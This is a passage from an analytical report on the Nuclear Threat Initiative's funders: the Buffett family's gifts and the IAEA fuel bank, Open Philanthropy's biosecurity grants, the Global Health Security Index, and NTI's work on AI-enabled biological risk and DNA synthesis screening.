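There is no good evidence that the fuel bank has persuaded any country not to enrich uranium. The UAE chose to import its fuel and gave $10 million to the bank, but it was already planning to rely on imports when it made the gift, nine years before the building opened. Iran, the country that supporters often had in mind, was enriching uranium long before the bank existed. It would also have had trouble qualifying, because the IAEA's board has spent much of the time since 2003 considering Iran's safeguards record.

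Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told Welna that the bank could help "even if no one ever takes out any of the fuel". With the bank in place, a government that builds an enrichment plant can less easily claim that it needs one in case its supplies stop, and other governments can press it harder about its motives. Bunn is right that a lack of withdrawals does not show that the bank has failed. But evidence for his argument would be a case in which a government gave up or delayed an enrichment plant partly because of the bank, and nobody seems to have found one.

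Buffett defended the gift as an insurer would, telling Welna that very small risks add up over time, so even a slight reduction is worth paying for. A 1% annual chance of disaster comes to about 39% over 50 years. This is a good reason to spend money on nuclear risk in general, but it doesn't show that the bank reduces the risk, or that $50 million would not have reduced it more elsewhere. Based on the record, I would count the bank only as a cheap extra safeguard whose effect is unproven.

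### What the Buffetts gave NTI itself

Buffett had been supporting NTI since 2002, when the fall in Turner's stock left it short of cash. These are the family's known gifts to NTI, leaving out the fuel bank:

| Years | Giver | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- |
| 2002 | Warren Buffett | $2.5 million | Reducing the risk of nuclear terrorism |
| 2008–2009 | Warren Buffett | $5 million | Securing nuclear material; public awareness |
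| 2012 | Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation | $6–7 million | "Project support" |
| 2020–2022 | Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation | $21.0 million | Not known |
| 2024 | Sherwood Foundation | $1 million | Campaign tied to the film *Oppenheimer* |

Buffett made the 2008–2009 gift jointly with Pete Peterson, and NTI's web pages give different totals for it. NTI's full announcement, *Pete Peterson and Warren Buffett to Provide Major Gift*, says that each man committed $2.5 million in 2008 and the same again in 2009, which makes $10 million. A one-line summary elsewhere on the site gives "a combined $5 million". The announcement is more likely to be right because it is more detailed, and the summary probably counts only one year or one donor.

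This money paid for work that NTI had designed. Part of it helped launch the World Institute for Nuclear Security, where people who guard nuclear material share what they have learned. Another part went to a survey of Russian research reactors that used highly enriched uranium, to find out which could convert to safer fuel or close. Nunn also valued the freedom to act quickly when an urgent opportunity arose. Peterson's foundation is still one of NTI's main supporters, so Buffett's involvement may have been valuable too.

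The largest sums came from the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, which Buffett founded with his late wife. Their daughter Susan chairs it and their son Peter is a director, according to ProPublica's *The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation*. The foundation mostly funds family planning, so NTI stands out in its 2012 grant list among clinics, reproductive health groups and college scholarships.

The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (Form 990-PF) for 2012 records a payment to NTI of between $6 million and $7 million; the scan is too poor for an exact figure. The payment equaled almost half of the $14.0 million NTI spent that year. NTI recorded only $4.0 million in contributions from all donors in 2012, so it must have counted at least $2 million of the payment as revenue in a different year. This is good evidence that multi-year pledges explain some of NTI's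 deficits in that period.

The figure for 2020–2022 comes from Grantable, a company that compiles tax filings. It lists three grants totalling $21,004,478, more than it records from any other grantmaker between 2019 and 2025. The grants equalled about a third of what NTI spent in those three years and about 1% of what the foundation gave away.

Those grants average $7.0 million a year, close to the 2012 payment, so the foundation may have given NTI a similar amount every year. If so, it gave about $75 million from 2012 to 2022, 50% more than the fuel bank gift. Two periods are not enough to establish this, but the foundation's returns for 2013 to 2019 would show whether it is true.

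Grantable lists nothing from the foundation after 2022, although it does list the Sherwood Foundation's $1 million in 2024. Susan Buffett, Warren's daughter, runs that foundation as well. Its stated purpose was an "Oppenheimer-Oscar campaign". NTI had begun using the film to reach a wider public in 2023, and in 2024 it ran a campaign called ["Make Nukes History"](), 

which used the attention around the Oscar-winning film to remind people that nuclear weapons still exist, according to NTI (2025). The grant therefore probably enlarged something that NTI already wanted to do.

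This steady support almost certainly mattered more to NTI as an organisation than the $50 million gift. The foundation's grants covered between a third and a half of NTI's spending in the years for which figures exist. None of the $50 million paid for salaries at NTI, and the years of diplomacy over the fuel bank took up senior staff time. NTI spent less than $15 million in every year from 2011 to 2017, so the gift either went through its accounts before then or went straight to the IAEA. The fuel bank did give NTI a rare achievement to show other donors, and it may have kept Buffett interested. "Project support" is the foundation's standard label for its grants, so it doesn't show whether the family chose the projects or left that to NTI.

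## Open Philanthropy's grants for biosecurity and AI-related biological risk

Open Philanthropy awarded NTI about $29.5 million between 2017 and 2023, all of it for work on biological threats. The money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It published its reasons for several of the grants, so its aims for NTI are better documented than those behind the Buffett family's later gifts.

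### NTI's biological work before 2017

NTI's main biological work in its first fifteen years was regional disease surveillance, in which neighbouring countries share information about outbreaks. NTI says it helped create networks in the Middle East, southern Africa and Southeast Asia, and then a "network of networks" to connect them. This public health work was useful against natural epidemics as well as attacks.

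NTI also paid for a 2004 study by the US National Academies, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which named seven kinds of experiment that deserve careful review before they begin. NTI says the study led the US government to change its oversight of such research and create a biosecurity advisory board. NTI was therefore already addressing the risks of such research, on a small scale, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy's first grant.

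### Eight grants

| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
| --- | ---: | --- | --- |
| February 2017 | $476,859 | Not stated | Planning the Global Health Security Index |
| October 2017 | $6,000,000 | 3 years | Expanding and sustaining the biosecurity programme |
| July 2018 | $3,556,773 | 2 years | Creating the Global Health Security Index |
| November 2018 | $1,904,942 | 3 years | Global catastrophic biological risks, including work on the Biological Weapons Convention |
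| February 2020 | $8,000,000 | 3 years | Catastrophic risks, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | Not stated | COVID-19 work |
| December 2021 | $1,250,000 | 2 years | Global catastrophic biological risks |
| 2023 | $7,831,500 | 3 years | Safeguarding gene synthesis, strengthening the regime against biological weapons, building the field |
| **Total** | **$29,520,074** | | |

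The size of the February 2020 grant is uncertain. Open Philanthropy lists it as $8 million, but Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, lists it as $7,000,045. Both say the amount changed in August 2020 and again in January 2021. Another funder may have given the remaining $999,955 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, or one of the two figures may be out of date.

The 2023 grant seems to appear in tax data as a gift from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. This is probably because Open Philanthropy usually recommends grants and others, such as Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund at the community foundation, pay them. The link between the gift and the grant is inferred from their matching amounts and is unconfirmed. If it is right, adding the community foundation's gift to Open Philanthropy's total would count the same $7.8 million twice.

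In 2025 the newest NTI grant on Open Philanthropy's website was still from 2023. NTI lists Coefficient Giving and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among its donors for 2025. Coefficient Giving may have paid an instalment of the 2023 grant or made a new one. The community foundation's gift could have come from an unrelated donor.

These grants account for little of the surge in NTI's contributions from 2017 to 2019. Open Philanthropy awarded $11.9 million in those years, about 11% of the $110 million in contributions that NTI recorded.

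### Why Open Philanthropy chose NTI

Open Philanthropy gave its fullest explanation for funding NTI's biosecurity work in *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*, about the $6 million grant of October 2017. It thought that biosecurity was neglected, especially the prevention of global catastrophic biological risks, which could do lasting damage to humanity as a whole. It admired NTI's record on nuclear security and its ability to work with foreign governments. It also had confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, who had handled health security and biodefence on the White House National Security Council staff and had joined NTI in March 2017 to lead its biological work.

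Open Philanthropy wrote that it did "not expect NTI to share our degree of focus" on preventing global catastrophes, and predicted a "moderate level of engagement" with the idea during the grant. It funded a programme it only partly agreed with because it hoped some of the work would be relevant to the largest risks.

The budget included about $2.1 million for staff time, $2.65 million for the direct costs of projects, $500,000 for overhead, and $750,000 for NTI to use on new ideas that might come up during the three years. The planned projects included biosecurity work in China, international norms for research that could be misused, and new approaches to detecting outbreaks.

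Open Philanthropy's main doubt was whether NTI could finish all of this in three years, since NTI still had to hire people. Open Philanthropy also expected NTI to get money from other funders for particular projects but little general support for the biosecurity programme. It did not discuss whether NTI might come to depend on Open Philanthropy's funding.

Before the award, Jaime Yassif, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity, met Cameron and NTI's executive vice president several times and commented on the proposed budget and project notes. The effect of her comments on the plans is not public. In the headline of its January 2018 announcement, NTI said the grant would "transform" its biosecurity mission.

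### Jaime Yassif's move to NTI

Yassif investigated the October 2017 grant and, according to Open Philanthropy, the July 2018 grant. The two grants totaled $9.6 million, almost a quarter of the roughly $40 million in biosecurity grants that she recommended and managed at Open Philanthropy. She had worked at NTI earlier in her career, according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*.

In November 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded NTI another $1.9 million. NTI announced the grant and Yassif's appointment together, and said that she would carry out the new projects it paid for. According to Open Philanthropy, her colleague Claire Zabel investigated this grant, which was a sensible precaution because Yassif had a personal interest in the outcome. Nothing in the public record suggests that Yassif and NTI were already discussing a job when she investigated the July grant, but neither organisation has published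 a timeline, so it can't be ruled out.

Yassif joined NTI in 2019 and later became vice president in charge of NTI | bio, according to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. Open Philanthropy's former programme officer was then running the programme it funded. She knew what Open Philanthropy valued and probably agreed with much of it, so NTI could have moved closer to its funder's priorities without any pressure. Her expertise was also a good reason to hire her, since the field has few specialists.

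She stepped down at the end of 2025 and then worked for NTI as a consultant. Jake Jordan took over in March 2026, according to NTI. Jordan had been a senior director at NTI | bio from 2018 to 2020 and, between those two jobs, held a senior position supporting DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### From disease surveillance to DNA screening

In 2018 NTI launched its Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, which Jordan led. The initiative looked for points at which someone could stop dangerous biological work early. One is the purchase of synthetic DNA, since a company that doesn't check its orders could supply part of a dangerous virus.

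NTI worked with industry to develop the Common Mechanism, a tool companies can use to screen their orders. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body in Geneva that grew out of this work, now distributes it, according to NTI. A shared tool makes screening cheaper for small companies, which might otherwise skip it, but it doesn't force any company to screen.

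Open Philanthropy's grants are consistent with this history. The 2017 grant covered norms for research that could be misused, and NTI launched the initiative the following year. By 2023, Open Philanthropy was explicitly funding efforts to safeguard gene synthesis worldwide. The grants don't show who thought of the idea, and NTI had already begun work on related questions through the National Academies study.

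The initiative also produced the Bio Funders Compact, whose signatories agree to consider safety and security when deciding which research to fund. Its first signatories, in June 2024, were the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, according to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*. Open Philanthropy was not among them, but NTI lists it as a participant in the first meeting of the related Bio Funders Forum that October.

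The stated purposes of the November 2018 grant included work on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. In August 2025 NTI | bio gave the treaty's member states proposals for showing that they comply, and it began a pilot project that uses AI to look for signs of illicit weapons work in public information. The work in China has also continued, and the 2025 dialogue with Chinese experts was the first held in person since 2018. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

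NTI has kept its older interest in public health. In 2026 it released an Africa Health Security Index, based on an earlier index that Open Philanthropy had paid for.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index scores countries out of 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to serious outbreaks. It also covers each country's health system and its political and economic risks, and it uses only public information. NTI created the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, and modelled it on NTI's own nuclear security index.

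Open Philanthropy gave $4.03 million in two grants. The other funders NTI names are the Gates Foundation, which gave $250,000, and the Robertson Foundation, which helped pay for the planning phase. The size of Robertson's grant is not public, but Open Philanthropy probably paid for most of the first edition.

The World Health Organization already assessed countries through the Joint External Evaluation. Open Philanthropy objected that a country could score well on it while being unprepared for a pandemic. It hoped that an independent index would resist political pressure and embarrass governments that spent too little. It was unsure whether the new index would measure preparedness any better, and whether there was enough public data.

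The first edition of the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first with 83.5 points. The COVID-19 pandemic began within months, and the United States went on to record more deaths from the disease than any other country. Abbey and colleagues (2020), in PLOS ONE, compared rich countries' scores with their early results in the pandemic and concluded that the index did not predict those results.

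Recorded deaths are a poor test, though. Countries that test more people record a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations, which the virus hit hardest. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in BMJ Global Health, adjusted for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths and correcting for age. They found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates. Some of the researchers worked at NTI or had helped to create the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the adjustments are reasonable.

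NTI replied to its critics that the index measures the tools a country has, and that a high score cannot guarantee that its leaders will use them well. This is partly fair, but the index was meant to take political risks into account, and a first-place ranking could easily reassure a government that needed a warning. Open Philanthropy had made almost the same complaint about the WHO's assessment. The index seems useful for finding gaps and comparing large groups of countries, but much less so for predicting how one country will do.

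The overall scores were never very reassuring. The average in 2021 was 38.9, according to NTI.

### How much NTI | bio depends on the money

The 2023 grant averages $2.61 million a year over three years. That is about 54% of the $4.85 million that NTI | bio spent in 2025, and 11% of NTI's total spending.

Around half is a reasonable guess for the share. The 54% estimate is correct if NTI spent the grant at a steady rate and all of it went to costs in the NTI | bio budget line. If a twelfth went to overhead, as in the 2017 grant, the share falls to about 49%. If NTI spent a fifth less or a fifth more than the steady rate in 2025, the 54% becomes 43% or 65%. Any other money NTI | bio had from Coefficient Giving that year, such as a newer grant, would raise the share.

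Open Philanthropy's support has not grown much. In 2019 three of its grants overlapped, and the same method gives $4.4 million for that year. Without the grant for the index, the total is $2.6 million, almost exactly the 2025 figure before adjusting for inflation.

The 2023 grant runs out in 2026. Without a renewal, NTI | bio would have to find other donors, draw on NTI's reserves, or shrink. NTI's net assets of $76.4 million at the end of 2024 were 29 times the annual value of the grant, but some of those assets may be restricted to other purposes.

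### Who pays for the work on AI

None of the published purposes of Open Philanthropy's grants to NTI mentions AI. The 2023 grant could still support work on AI, because its stated purpose gives gene synthesis, the weapons regime and field-building only as examples.

Gene synthesis has also become partly an AI problem. Researchers have shown that AI can redesign a harmful protein so that screening tools no longer recognise the DNA that encodes it. NTI reports that an update to several tools raised detection of these variants to 72% on average, and to 97% for those most likely to work. Staff who work on screening therefore have to work on AI as well, regardless of how their grant is labelled.

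In NTI's first major report on AI-related biological risk, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) thank Fidelity Charitable rather than Open Philanthropy. Fidelity Charitable hosts donor-advised funds, so the original donor could be any of its many clients.

NTI's main AIxBio project is the AIxBio Global Forum, which first met in 2024. It has more than 25 members, including people from Google DeepMind, RAND, IBBIS, Tianjin University and Twist Bioscience. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* names no funder. One member comes from Sentinel Bio, which makes biosecurity grants but is not on NTI's list of 2025 donors.

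In June 2025 the Forum published a statement calling for safeguards on AI that can help engineer living things. More than 35 experts signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its working groups have since produced more practical proposals:

- NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that developers set access to a tool according to its risk, and check that users have a legitimate reason to use it.
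- Two "horizon scans" in 2026 summarised recent advances and forecast what may come next.
- A prototype made with the company Lattice Automation attaches a signed record to a DNA or protein sequence, showing how someone designed or changed it.
- A group launched in summer 2026 with Concordia AI, and with technical input from SecureBio, is working on common standards for testing what AI models can do in biology.

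The British and Canadian governments may have paid for some of this, but they cannot have been the main source of money for NTI | bio. Only 3% of NTI's 2025 income came from governments. If income was close to spending, that was about $700,000 for everything governments supported at NTI.

Open Philanthropy's money probably paid for some AIxBio work, mostly through salaries. It covered about half of NTI | bio's costs when AI was one of the programme's main subjects. The totals don't prove this, because the other half, about $2.2 million in 2025, could have paid for all the AI projects. NTI's separate FutureSafe programme on AI may have had different donors.

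In a call for biosecurity proposals due by 11 May 2026, the funder, Coefficient Giving, warned that AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons. The Forum's work would fit that call well, so a future grant to NTI may mention AI explicitly.
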